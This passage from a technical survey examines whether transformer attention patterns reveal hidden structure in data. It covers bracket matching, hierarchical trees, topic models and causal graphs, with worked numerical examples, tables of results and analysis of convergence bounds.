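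A reader would hope to find a "stack-like" pattern, in which each position attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had observed this pattern in trained heads, and others had built networks that use it. Wen and colleagues asked whether a network needs this pattern.

### Different attention, same prediction

In the string `( { } ( )`, only the first bracket is unmatched, so if the next bracket closes, it must be `)`. With q = 0.5, the correct probabilities are 0.5 for `)`, 0.25 for `(` and 0.25 for `{`.

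Suppose the first layer of a two-layer network has stored each bracket's type and depth. The second layer multiplies each stored vector by a trained value matrix to get a value vector. Suppose also that the three opening brackets have perpendicular value vectors u, v and w, that each closing bracket has the negative of its partner's vector, and that a start token before the string has a value vector of zero. The table lists three ways the last position could divide its attention.

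| Token | Value vector | Stack-like | Uniform | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| `(` | u | 1 | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| `{` | v | 0 | 1/6 | 0.3 |
| `}` | −v | 0 | 1/6 | 0.3 |
| `(` | w | 0 | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| `)` | −w | 0 | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | | u | u/6 | 0.1u |

Matched brackets cancel, and layer normalisation then rescales each sum to length one. The feed-forward layers therefore receive exactly u in all three cases and make the same prediction. A readout that takes the largest entry would find the right bracket in the first pattern and nothing in the second. In the third, it would pick the curly brackets, which have no effect on the output. In this network, bracket matching is visible in the value vectors, where partners point in opposite directions.

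Wen and colleagues prove a general version. Their main theorem gives a condition that separates the attention patterns that solve the task from those that do not. For any matching pair, the attention score of the opening bracket minus that of the closing one must be the same whichever closing bracket is attending. If the difference is always a, the opening bracket gets eᵃ times its partner's weight, and the network can compensate by making the partner's value vector eᵃ times as long. The scores of the opening brackets remain free, so the solutions form a continuous family.

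The condition is necessary because the correct prediction must stay the same however many copies of a matched pair are inserted into a string. If the pair's contributions do not cancel, they add up with each copy until they dominate the sum, and after normalisation the network can no longer identify which opening bracket is unmatched.

Uniform attention meets the condition trivially, and the researchers prove that a two-layer network with uniform attention can generate bracket strings of any length. The first layer averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. The start token contributes a constant to the same average, and dividing by that contribution recovers the depth. When the researchers fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the network, accuracy exceeded 99%.

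The theorem assumes that the first layer outputs only type and depth. Its construction uses six feed-forward steps after the second attention layer and normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. In the usual GPT layout, which normalises after the addition, the condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees a solution for strings of every length.

### What training finds

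Many solutions exist, and training does not always produce the readable one. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types and a maximum depth of four. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of the plotted attention patterns were not stack-like. The patterns changed with the random seed, the learning rate and the encoding of positions.

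The variation between two networks is the sum of squared differences between their attention patterns on the same string, averaged over 40 random starts. On a string of 16 brackets, it was 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for those without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. Trained networks therefore differed from each other almost as much as random patterns did. Fixing the first layer to output bracket type and depth reduced the variation to 0.24, but most patterns were still not stack-like, so agreement between runs did not make them readable.

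The variation was larger still in deeper networks. Across three-layer networks, the third layer's variation on 19-token strings was between 23.6 and 25.7, compared with 3.33 for random patterns. The variation can exceed the random value because random patterns are diffuse, whereas two heads that concentrate on different tokens in a row differ by 2 in that row. The first layer varied little, but its attention was close to uniform, so it gave no information about the brackets either.

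These experiments are good evidence that the stack-like pattern is not the normal outcome. They do not show how often it occurs, because the paper relies on plots and does not report what share of networks learned the pattern. The networks also had only one head per layer, so the experiments do not show whether one of several heads would become readable.

How closely a network met the balance condition predicted its behaviour better than the appearance of its attention patterns did. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, networks that violated the condition more were less accurate. Penalising networks for changing their prediction when matched brackets were added before a string reduced the violations and improved accuracy. In a second test, on strings that could end with unmatched brackets, violations did not correlate with accuracy, but the penalty still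 helped.

A readable attention pattern can also be irrelevant. In some networks trained to copy bracket strings, heads attended neatly to closing brackets. But the residual stream can do the copying without attention, as in the one-layer Markov networks described earlier.

Reading weights instead of attention has the same problem. Another theorem considers networks made by deleting weights from a large random transformer. With high probability, two different sets of deletions produce networks that compute two different functions but share any one chosen weight matrix. In principle, then, a single matrix is not enough to determine what a network computes. Because these networks are not trained, the theorem is little evidence of how often trained networks would mislead a reader.

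Wen and colleagues conclude that claims based on a single head can also mislead. They allow that some heads may be readable, and they see no conflict between their conclusion and work that traces a complete circuit through one model.

### A tree whose levels appear in successive layers

The favourable case also has a hidden structure, but it stays in the same place in every sequence. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) uses sequences generated from a binary tree. A root symbol from an alphabet of four produces two children, each child produces two more, and after four rounds the tree has 16 leaves at the bottom. The network receives only the leaves, never the 15 symbols above them. The 16 possible pairs of children are divided equally among the four parent symbols, so a pair always identifies its parent.

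The network was a standard transformer with four layers, one head per layer and 128-entry vectors. It had to fill in one masked leaf, and each position could attend in both directions. Since the tree is known, the researchers could compare its predictions with the exact probabilities from belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities up and down the tree. The two matched closely, even on sequences of uniformly random symbols, where there was more scatter.

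A parameter k controls how much of the hierarchy the data contain. The generator draws the 2ᵏ symbols at level k independently given the root, which removes the structure between the root and that level, so only blocks of 2⁴⁻ᵏ neighbouring leaves remain strongly dependent. The researchers trained a separate network for each k on 262,144 sequences and averaged its attention over 10,000 sequences.

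| k | Strongly dependent leaves | Average attention after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | Nearly uniform in all layers |
| 3 | Pairs | Concentrated on the nearest neighbour |
| 2 | Blocks of 4 | Blocks of up to about 4 |
| 1 | Blocks of 8 | Blocks that follow the levels of the tree across the layers |
| 0 | All 16 | Similar to k = 1, because the tree has the same shape |

The strongest part of this evidence is that the blocks changed with k, shrinking and vanishing as the researchers removed levels from the tree. Blocks that came from the architecture would have appeared whatever the data. However, the researchers compared the maps with the tree only by eye and did not score how well they matched.

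Garnier-Brun and colleagues also built by hand a four-layer network that performs belief propagation, and its attention resembles the trained maps. In layer 1, the first leaf attends to its sibling, leaf 2. It then puts attention weight 0.5 on each of leaves 3 and 4 in layer 2, 0.25 on each of leaves 5 to 8 in layer 3, and 0.125 on each of leaves 9 to 16 in layer 4. When the first leaf attends to a group, every leaf in that group already holds a summary of the whole group. The feed-forward layers combine this summary with the one for the first leaf's own group, producing a single summary for the next level. Belief propagation normally goes up the tree and back down, which would take eight layers, but the construction avoids the downward pass by storing 16 extra numbers at each position. It needs vectors of 28 entries, well within the 128 available.

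Unlike the maps in earlier sections, these maps show groups of leaves rather than edges. The first layer groups leaves into pairs, and later layers group them into fours and then eights. Treating each leaf's largest entry in layer 1 as its parent would make leaves 1 and 2 each other's parents. Together, the nested groups give the shape of the hidden tree, but not the symbols at its nodes.

The vectors at each position encoded the hidden symbols. The researchers froze the trained network and trained small classifiers to predict a leaf's ancestors from its vector after each layer. Accuracy was high for ancestors up to the level matching the layer and fell for higher ones. Because a classifier could learn the grammar itself instead of reading it from the network, the researchers also trained classifiers on only the first and last positions and tested them on all positions. Accuracy dropped somewhat,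 but the order of the levels remained. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) cites similar results on richer grammars from Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that the hidden states of trained transformers encoded a grammar's non-terminals, the unseen symbols that stand for phrases.

Two further results limit what the attention maps establish. When the same architecture learned to predict the root instead of a masked leaf, blocks still appeared in its attention, but its layers were hard to match to levels. The network predicts the root from all 16 final vectors at once, so no single position has to gather all the information. Four layers happened to give a readable arrangement, but a network does not need one layer per level, since a three-layer network performed about as well as a four-layer one on the root task.

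As with Markov chains, the stage of training matters. Networks learned the short-range levels first, and as training continued, their predictions matched algorithms that use progressively more of the tree, so an attention map taken early would probably lack the upper levels. Masked training took about 1,000 passes through the data, compared with about 10 for the root task.

### Topics in embeddings and in attention

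Topics are a looser kind of hidden structure, in which word order doesn't matter. Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, generated documents from ten topics, each with ten words of its own. Each document mixes a few topics, and the model fills in masked words. To do this, it mostly needs to know the topics of the visible words.

They show that a one-layer transformer can store the topics in different components. With uniform attention and only the word vectors trained, the best vectors have larger dot products, on average, between words of the same topic. If the word vectors are instead fixed one-hot codes, the value matrix develops blocks, one per topic. Training only the value matrix, with uniform attention, gave a loss only slightly higher than training everything. Learning attention therefore adds little, though trained attention also comes to favour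 words of the same topic.

The theorem about attention explains how loosely the loss constrains it. Let α be the attention to a different word of the same topic and β the attention to another copy of the same word, both as multiples of the attention to a word from another topic. With v words per topic, the loss depends only on the average

(v − 1)/v × α + 1/v × β.

With ten words per topic, α = 5 and β = 5 give an average of 5, and so do α = 0 and β = 50. In the first case a word attends to its whole topic, and in the second it attends to copies of itself and ignores the rest of its topic. Both predict equally well because the value matrix adds up the attention within each topic. As with the brackets, a quantity summed over tokens is fixed but can be divided among them in different ways.

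The theorem also bounds the optimal average, but only in the limit of many topics. With the masking rates used in the experiments, the lower bound is about 0.58(τ − 1), where τ is the number of topics in a document, and the upper bound is thousands of times the total number of topics. These bounds predict that attention favours the same topic once τ reaches three, but not how strongly.

The researchers then looked for topics in language models trained on natural text. They fitted 100 topics to a sample of Wikipedia, kept only words that clearly belonged to one topic, and divided the average similarity or attention between words of the same topic by the average between words of different topics. The table gives the results for the strictest selection of words.

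| Model | Similarity of word vectors (cosine) | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| ALBERT | 5.64 | 1.33 |
| BART | 2.80 | 1.35 |
| ELECTRA | 5.98 | 2.14 |
| RoBERTa | 6.44 | 1.40 |
| BERT with random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every trained model exceeds 1 on both measures, and the untrained one does not. The two columns are not directly comparable, because a cosine close to zero in the denominator can make a ratio very large. An attention ratio of 1.3 is only an average tendency, so it would not let a reader assign a particular word to a topic from one row of attention. The topics also come from a fitted model rather than a known generator.

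### When attention reveals a hidden structure

These results suggest that attention reveals a hidden structure when the loss depends on which tokens each position attends to, but not when other components can compensate for a different attention pattern. For brackets, the value vectors cancel the contribution of any attention spread over matched pairs. For topics, the value matrix adds up attention within a topic, and the word vectors can store the topics without attention. For trees, attention was easier to read in the masked-leaf task, where the leaf's own vector has to gather information from across the sequence, than in the root task, which relaxes that requirement.

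Both groups fixed the attention to be uniform and performance barely suffered, which is direct evidence for the unfavourable half of this condition. Garnier-Brun and colleagues did not report the same test. Their network, with its 128-entry vectors, might also manage with uniform attention, since one-hot codes for all 16 leaves take up only 64 entries and the wide feed-forward layers could do the remaining computation. If so, training would have produced the readable solution even though the network didn't need it.

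Other differences between the studies could also explain the contrast. The tree occupies the same positions in every sequence, so averaging attention over 10,000 sequences sharpens the pattern, whereas the position of a matching bracket varies from string to string. The tree networks could also attend in both directions, and the researchers gave them as many layers as the tree has levels. Garnier-Brun and colleagues describe trees whose shape varies between sequences as a challenge for future work. Measuring how much attention varies between random starts on such data, as Wen and colleagues did for brackets, would help separate the effect of a fixed layout from that of the loss.

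## Extracting a graph from an ordinary transformer

Unlike the disentangled networks in most of the earlier cases, an ordinary transformer has no separate block of weights for positions, so finding a graph in one takes a calculation. The result then needs checking.

### What carries over from the simplified model

Nichani and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that for every ordinary transformer with only attention layers, there is a disentangled one with the same number of layers and heads that gives the same output on every sequence. Every disentangled transformer can also be matched by an ordinary one in this way, if the ordinary transformer's vectors are long enough. For two layers with one head each, ten letters and 20 positions, the vectors need 120 entries.

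The proof includes a recipe for the conversion. Let the columns of E be the letter vectors and the columns of P the position vectors. If a first-layer head has query matrix Q and key matrix K, its weights in the disentangled version are

Ã = ZᵀQKᵀZ, with Z = [E P].

This matrix has the same four blocks as before, and the position block is PᵀQKᵀP. In later layers, Z gains columns for what each earlier head may have written, so each layer multiplies the width of Z by one plus its number of heads. For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, Z would end up with more than 10¹⁸ columns, so the conversion is practical only for small models or first layers.

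The theorem leaves out three features of ordinary transformers:

- Feed-forward layers. The first attention layer comes before any of them, so the formula still gives its scores. Later layers receive vectors that a nonlinear function has changed, and no fixed matrix Z describes those.
- Normalisation. Many transformers rescale each vector before attention. This roughly divides a score by the lengths of the two vectors involved. The length of the attending token's vector only sharpens or flattens its row, but the lengths of the attended tokens' vectors can change which one scores highest.
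- Short vectors. The theorem holds for vectors of any length, but if they have fewer entries than there are letters and positions, some of the vectors must be combinations of others. The network then cannot set the four blocks independently. Nichani and colleagues' ordinary transformer had 30 entries for ten letters and 20 positions, just enough to avoid this. Language models have far more tokens than entries.

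### The readout on four tokens

The readout for a first-layer head has five steps.

1. Compute the position scores PᵀQKᵀP.
2. Set the scores for later positions to minus infinity.
3. Apply softmax to each row.
4. Ignoring the diagonal, record an edge wherever the attention exceeds a chosen threshold.
5. Compare the recorded edges with the adjacency matrix.

In a four-token example, token 2 depends on token 1, token 4 depends on token 3, and tokens 1 and 3 are roots. Each position vector has two entries. The query matrix maps this vector to the second entry minus the first, and the key matrix maps it to three times the first entry. The score for a pair is the attending token's query times the attended token's key.

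| Position | Vector | Query | Key | Attention to 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1 | 3 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.953 | 0.047 | | |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 1 | −3 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 | |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.907 | 0.045 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the readout finds both true edges and a false one from token 1 to token 3. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.8. No threshold gives the right graph, because the false edge has more attention than the true edge into token 4.

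The false edge appears because token 3 is a root and attends to the first token, as roots seemed to do in Nichani and colleagues' ordinary transformer. Treating attention to the first token as "no parent" would remove both the false edge and the true edge into token 2. A dedicated beginning-of-sequence token avoids this problem.

### Weights that differ while the attention stays the same

The query and key matrices have no meaning individually, because only their product affects the scores. For example, doubling Q and halving K leaves the scores unchanged. As in Wei and colleagues' networks, adding the same constant to every score in a row also does not change the softmax output.

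The position vectors are also ambiguous. Every token has exactly one letter and one position, so adding a vector c to all position vectors and subtracting it from all letter vectors changes the position scores but leaves every input the same. In the example, if c = (0, −2), the query numbers become −3, −1, −1 and −3, while the key numbers stay the same. Tokens 2 and 3 now seem to put 0.95 of their attention on themselves, and the readout misses the edge from token 1 to token 2, although the network's computation hasn't changed. Adding the average letter vector to every position vector before the first step solves this problem, because the c subtracted from the letter vectors then cancels the c added to the position vectors.

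Even the corrected position scores may not describe what the head does on a particular sequence. Suppose the letters A and B have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average is zero, so the table above still holds. But on the sequence B B A A, token 4 puts 0.995 of its attention on token 2 instead of its parent. The letter vectors are parallel to two of the position vectors, so the head cannot separate letter from position.

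If the graph is the same in every sequence, researchers can avoid some of these problems by averaging the model's attention patterns, as Nichani and colleagues did, because the average includes the effects of letters and normalisation.

### Checking an edge by intervention

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not whether later layers use it. Researchers can test a link by blocking it, which means setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, and checking whether the prediction changes.

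With the five-token graph and β₂ = 10, the hand-built network predicted B and C with probability 0.498 each for the earlier sequence B A A B C A, because the parents of tokens 4 and 5 are both A. If we block token 5's attention to its parent, token 3, its attention spreads evenly over the other four tokens, only one of which is an A. Token 5 then matches the final A poorly, and the probability of C falls below 0.001.

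Another test is to change the parent's letter. If token 3 becomes a C, token 5 no longer counts as following an A, and the prediction again moves to B. This test is less specific than blocking the attention, which affects only one link. Token 3 is also a child of token 1, so changing its letter also changes the evidence about what follows a B.

If blocking a link changes the prediction, the model uses that link, but the generator may not. In the four-token example, if a second layer uses the head's output in the usual way, it will count token 3 as a child of token 1, and blocking this false edge will change some predictions. The average loss over many sequences is more informative, because blocking a true edge discards valid evidence about the rule and should raise the loss, while blocking the false edge removes misleading evidence and should lower it. The result still needs careful interpretation,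 since the network was never trained with blocked links.

With numerical data, researchers can shift an input slightly instead of replacing it. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* tests transformers trained to forecast time series by moving each input by one standard deviation and measuring the average change in the forecasts. These changes correlated strongly with the gradient scores used to recover the graph. The correlation was stronger on linear data, where the model had learned the graph more accurately.

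### Attention as a total effect

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, propose a different reading, in which attention shows the influence of ancestors as well as parents. They start from a linear model in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise. With the weights in a matrix G and the noise in U, the model is X = GX + U, which gives

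X = (I − G)⁻¹U.

Entry (i, j) of (I − G)⁻¹ is the sum of the effects of j on i along all directed paths. An attention layer computes its output as AV, where A is the attention pattern and V contains the value vectors. Rohekar and colleagues match A to (I − G)⁻¹ and V to the noise.

For example, suppose token 2 depends on token 1 and token 3 on token 2, both with weight 0.5. The total effect on token 3 is 0.25 from token 1, 0.5 from token 2 and 1 from itself. Normalised to sum to one, these become attention weights of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57. A readout with a threshold of 0.1 would wrongly record token 1 as a parent of token 3. A follow-up on masked attention, *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024), divides each row by its diagonal entry, which restores 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Inverting the resulting matrix would then show that token 3 has only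 one parent, token 2.

ABCD treats AAᵀ as the covariance of the tokens and calculates partial correlations from it, rather than inverting the matrix. A partial correlation measures how strongly two tokens are related when others are held fixed. In the example, tokens 1 and 3 have a partial correlation of zero given token 2, so a standard causal discovery algorithm removes the edge between them. The algorithm returns a set of graphs that fit the correlations equally well, and it can allow for unobserved common causes. ABCD uses the attention in the last layer to produce a separate set of graphs for each sequence.

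The covariance is AAᵀ only if the value vectors of different tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rohekar and colleagues justify this with the central limit theorem, but that theorem is about the shape of a distribution and doesn't make tokens uncorrelated. In a deep model, earlier layers have mixed information between tokens, so correlations are likely. The choice of the last layer is also questionable. In Nichani and colleagues' network, the first layer holds the graph, and the last layer shows the result of a search. Their network predicts only one final token, so it falls outside the theorem behind ABCD, but it shows that the graph can be in an earlier layer.

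The 2023 experiments test explanations of predictions, not recovery of a known graph. The researchers looked for the smallest set of words that led a BERT model to classify an IMDB film review as positive or negative. They compared their method with two searches that use attention weights directly. The smarter of the two adds a word only if doing so narrows the gap between the model's first and second choices. The table gives the average number of words in the explanation, over 25,000 reviews for each length.

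| Method | 20 tokens | 30 tokens | 40 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention search | 5.52 | 8.88 | 12.71 | 13.14 |
| Smarter attention search | 3.62 | 4.63 | 6.03 | 6.41 |
| Causal graph from attention | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.58 | 3.53 |

For one negative review, the attention searches picked "bad" along with "pizza" or "cinema", while the new method picked "bad" and "but". On film recommendations from the MovieLens data, the new method found smaller explanations than the plain attention search in about 25% of sessions and larger ones in about 10%. To check an explanation, the researchers removed its films from the session and ran the recommender again. These results suggest that partial correlations are better than raw attention at finding the inputs that matter to a model, but nobody knows the true graph of a film review, so the results can't confirm that the graphs are correct.

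The follow-up uses Othello and chess, where moves can be checked against the rules. A model trained on games that people played to win had to continue sequences of random legal moves. Rohekar and colleagues used the independence test results to score their confidence in each recovered graph. The model was more likely to choose a legal move when confidence was high, and when it chose illegal moves, the method failed to find a clear structure. However, some sequences may be easier for the model, which would improve both the moves and the confidence without making the graph correct.

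### Gradients in time-series models

Simulated time series are a more direct test because their graph and order are known. In the forecasting study mentioned above, each token is the value of one variable at one past time step, and a parent is a past value that enters the equation for a current one. The researchers read the graph from gradients, which measure how much the prediction changes when an input changes slightly.

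Their theorem says that the past value x is a parent of y exactly when

average of (∂ log p(y | past) / ∂x)² > 0.

It assumes that variables do not affect each other within a time step, that the model's input reaches far enough back, that no effects cancel exactly, and that unobserved variables do not link y to values that are not its parents. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance σ², the score equals the average squared slope of the best forecast, divided by σ².

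Suppose y is 0.8 times x plus noise, and another past value w is strongly correlated with x. Then w is also correlated with y, so correlation would suggest that both x and w are parents of y. But the best forecast depends only on x, so the gradient score is 0.64/σ² for x and zero for w.

In practice, the researchers use layer-wise relevance propagation, which multiplies each input by a modified gradient, and average the absolute values. The result differs from the quantity in the theorem, but both rank inputs in the same order when the forecast is linear and the inputs are standardised. A letter cannot be changed by a small amount, so the nearest equivalent for token sequences is to swap one letter for another.

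The simulated systems had 10 to 50 variables with three parents each on average, and the transformers had four heads and either one or four layers. Attention gave much more accurate graphs in one-layer models than in four-layer models, where it revealed little about the graph. The one-layer graphs from attention also agreed better with those from gradients. With gradients, however, the four-layer models were better at recovering nonlinear and long-range dependencies. The paper plots this comparison but doesn't give F1 scores in the text.

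Turning scores into edges is also difficult with gradients. The researchers mostly kept the k highest-scoring candidates for each variable, which requires guessing the number of parents. They also tried keeping every score above an even share, but precision fell as the number of past steps grew. *Transforming Causality* (2025) divides each variable's scores by the largest one and then applies a threshold. The best candidate always scores 1, so every variable gets at least one parent, even if it is really a root.

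The researchers also tested gradient scores on CausalTime, a benchmark with air quality, traffic and medical data. The table gives AUROC and AUPRC for each dataset. AUROC is the probability that a true edge scores higher than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall. The transformer had one layer, one head and a penalty that favours sparse gradients. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network without attention, used the same readout. The other results come from an earlier paper.

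| Method | Air quality | Traffic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granger causality | 0.454 / 0.635 | 0.419 / 0.279 | 0.574 / 0.421 |
| PCMCI (independence tests) | 0.527 / 0.673 | 0.542 / 0.347 | 0.699 / 0.508 |
| LCCM | 0.857 / 0.926 | 0.555 / 0.591 | 0.801 / 0.755 |
| JRNGC-F (neural Granger method) | 0.928 / 0.783 | 0.729 / 0.594 | 0.754 / 0.726 |
| Transformer with gradients | 0.866 / 0.699 | 0.703 / 0.570 | 0.724 / 0.651 |
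| MLP with gradients | 0.913 / 0.752 | 0.635 / 0.481 | 0.872 / 0.826 |

The researchers report that the transformer ranks among the top three methods on air quality and traffic, which is true by AUROC if we leave out their own MLP. By AUPRC, the transformer ranks tenth of 16 methods on air quality and sixth on traffic.

Existing forecasting models are less reliable. Without further training, Chronos-2, a large pretrained model, forecast three linear datasets well, but the graphs extracted from it were imperfect. Fine-tuning helped, and so did adding a random vector to identify each variable, even without fine-tuning. Unobserved common causes are a problem for any of these transformers, and the extracted graphs contained more false links as the simulations included more hidden variables.

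### Whether attention is evidence of dependence

The best experimental evidence for this view comes from Nichani and colleagues, who found that the average first-layer attention of an ordinary transformer came close to the adjacency matrix. The one-layer time-series models also support it. *Causal Discovery with Inverted Self-attention for Multivariate Time Series* (2026) builds on this view by making each token an entire series. The model's attention matrix then has one row and one column per series, and the researchers interpret its entries as links between the series.

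The strongest evidence against reading a causal graph from attention is the comparison between one-layer and four-layer forecasters. The gradients show that the four-layer models had learned dependencies that their attention did not reveal. The bracket-matching networks are further evidence, since they predicted correctly with many different attention patterns. In the 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*, which both sides cite, Jain and Wallace had already warned against treating attention weights as explanations of a model's output.

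*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that flat lists of scores cannot faithfully explain a time-series model as a whole, and that an explanation should be a directed graph. A gradient readout that scores every pair of variables and lags produces such a graph but doesn't show where the model stores it. The MLP had a higher AUROC than the transformer on two of the three CausalTime datasets, and a convolutional network matched the deep transformer in many of the simulations. Since neither has attention, a graph recovered from gradients is evidence that the model's predictions depend on the right inputs, not that its attention identifies them.

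## How noise and graph size affect recovery

Most of the experiments so far used one noise level and small or very regular graphs, so they show that attention can reveal a graph but not when it fails to. For the simplest tasks, the formulas from earlier sections can partly predict when it fails.

### Noise in the permutation example

In the earlier ten-letter permutation example, a child copies its parent's letter through the permutation σ with probability λ and otherwise takes a random letter, so a lower λ means more noise. The χ² information is 9λ² between a token and its parent and 9λ⁴ between a token and its grandparent.

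The last column of the table instead uses the copying rule from the task in which every prompt has a new tree. It gives the average amount, in nats, by which each example raises the parent's score above the grandparent's. All the values are calculated for this worked example, not measured in trained networks.

| λ | χ² information with parent | χ² information with grandparent | Gap | Parent's lead per example |
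|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 1.69 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 4.41 | 2.16 | 2.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 7.29 | 5.90 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 8.82 | 8.65 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The gap in information between the parent and the grandparent is widest at λ = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The parent carries little information when there is more noise, and when there is less, copying rarely fails, so the grandparent carries almost as much as the parent.

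The lead per example also peaks in the middle and falls to about 0.06 at both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.99. At either value, a network would need almost 90 examples to reach the average odds that ten examples give at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.1, an example that separates the parent from the grandparent multiplies the odds by only 2.1. At λ = 0.99, such an example multiplies them by 991 but is rare, and the two are still exactly tied after ten examples in 91% of prompts.

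The gradient that trains Nichani and colleagues' network behaves differently, because its score g equals the χ² information only at the true parent. The grandparent's score averages (f − 1)λ³, where f is the average number of letters that σ leaves unchanged. For random permutations f is 1, so the grandparent's score averages zero at every noise level. But in the five-token tree the parent's sibling scores 9λ⁴, so the gradient's gap equals the gap in the table. No token in a chain has a parent's sibling, and the parent's lead over the best other candidate grows from 2.2 at λ = 0.5 to 6.0 at λ = 0.9.

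The variety of rules also matters. Suppose every σ only swaps letters in pairs and leaves one letter unchanged on average. Applying σ three times is then the same as applying it once, so a token is related to its great-grandparent as it is to its parent, but with more noise. The great-grandparent scores 9λ⁴, and the parent's lead in a chain at λ = 0.9 falls from 6.0 to 1.4. Low noise therefore hurts this kind of training only when the graph or the rules make another token resemble the parent in this way.

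Nichani and colleagues prove a guaranteed margin of γ³/(2S), which does not follow any of these curves. In this example γ must be below 1 − λ, so the guaranteed margin is at most 0.036 at λ = 0.1 and 0.00005 at λ = 0.9. This guarantee is weakest where the parent's χ² information is largest.

### The noise level in the experiments

The experiments set noise through the Dirichlet parameter α instead of λ. The two can be compared by the average squared distance between a row of the rule and the uniform distribution. With ten letters, this distance is 0.9λ² for permutation rules and 0.9/(10α + 1) for Dirichlet rules. By this measure, the usual setting of α = 0.1 corresponds to λ of about 0.71, where the χ² gap in the permutation example is widest. The actual gaps may differ because the comparison covers only how uneven the rows are. For graphs with several parents, Nichani and colleagues used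 α = 1, which corresponds to λ of about 0.30 per row.

With S letters, the equivalent λ is 1/√(Sα + 1). If α stays at 0.1, λ falls from 0.82 for five letters to 0.41 for 50. Wei and colleagues used α = 0.1 by default, so they probably changed the noise along with the alphabet size when they compared alphabets of 10, 30 and 50 letters. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether size, noise or both caused the small rise in error they found.

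### The information gap and training time

The main convergence theorem in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* links training time to the information gap Δ, the smallest gap between the best and second-best candidates across all heads and all tokens with parents. One token with two close candidates therefore worsens the bound for every token.

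With K heads, T tokens and learning rate η, a sufficient number of steps is

4KT² log T / (ηΔ) + 4KT·I·log(I/a) / (aηΔ),

where a is the attention error that the researchers will accept and I is the largest score.

Going from 10 to 100 tokens at the same Δ multiplies the first term by 200 (a factor of 100 from T² times 2 from the logarithm) and the second by only 10. If I = 1 and a = 0.1, the two terms are equal at ten tokens, so the bound grows by a factor of about 105.

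One factor of T appears because the objective averages over all tokens, so each row receives only a share of the gradient. Raising the learning rate in proportion to T would cancel this factor. The other factor appears because softmax initially gives each candidate about 1/T of the attention at late positions, and the gradient on an entry is proportional to that entry's attention.

The gradient equation can be solved exactly for a row where only the parent has a nonzero score. In that case, the last token's attention on its parent takes about 53 times as many steps to reach 0.9 with 100 tokens as with 10, so the bound overstates the slowdown here.

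When each token has one parent, the χ² version of the score equals Nichani and colleagues' gradient score g, so Δ for the five-token tree is the gap listed in the noise table. Compared with its value at λ = 0.71, the leading term of the bound is 25 times as large at λ = 0.1 and 13 times as large at λ = 0.99.

Cheng and colleagues tested both trends. They varied the length by joining copies of a small graph end to end with the same transition rule, which kept Δ constant. They varied Δ by changing the probabilities in the rule while keeping the graph the same. The number of steps grew linearly with T² log T in the first test and with 1/Δ in the second, and they conclude that the bound is tight in both T and Δ.

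The length test is a favourable case for recovery. Tokens in different copies are independent, so every candidate added from another copy scores zero, and every parent stays within the same small block. If a graph instead grows by adding tokens at the end, Δ can only stay the same or fall, because the earlier gaps remain and the new tokens add new gaps. The length test holds Δ constant, which removes one of the main ways that size could make recovery harder.

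### Which divergence trains fastest

Cheng and colleagues also trained on sequences of 100 tokens with three versions of their score. Versions with a larger Δ converged faster, with χ² the fastest and KL the slowest. The same held with ten tokens, where they compared four versions (KL, Hellinger, Pearson's χ² and Neyman's χ²). But they suggest in their introduction that χ² may not be the most effective choice, so the experiments support checking Δ for the data at hand rather than always using the same divergence.

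Part of the difference in speed comes from scale. Doubling the function f that defines a divergence doubles Δ, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. When dependence is weak, χ² information is about twice mutual information in nats, so the KL version would recover some of the lost speed with a larger learning rate. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate for each version.

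The 100-token run tracked how quickly the objective approached its maximum, which does not reveal how many edges the heads recovered.

### Estimation error and false parents

For tokens with parents, the theorem allows errors of up to Δ/4 in the estimated scores. Roots are more sensitive because their true scores are all zero, so any change in their attention comes from estimation error.

Cheng and colleagues bound how far a root's attention can drift from an even spread. For a root at position 10 with an attention error of 0.1, the bound allows a drift as large as the even share (0.11) once the estimation error exceeds about Δ/330. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the estimation error from Δ/4 to Δ/330 would take almost 7,000 times as many samples. The bound may be very loose, but it suggests that recovering edges needs much less data than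 recognising roots.

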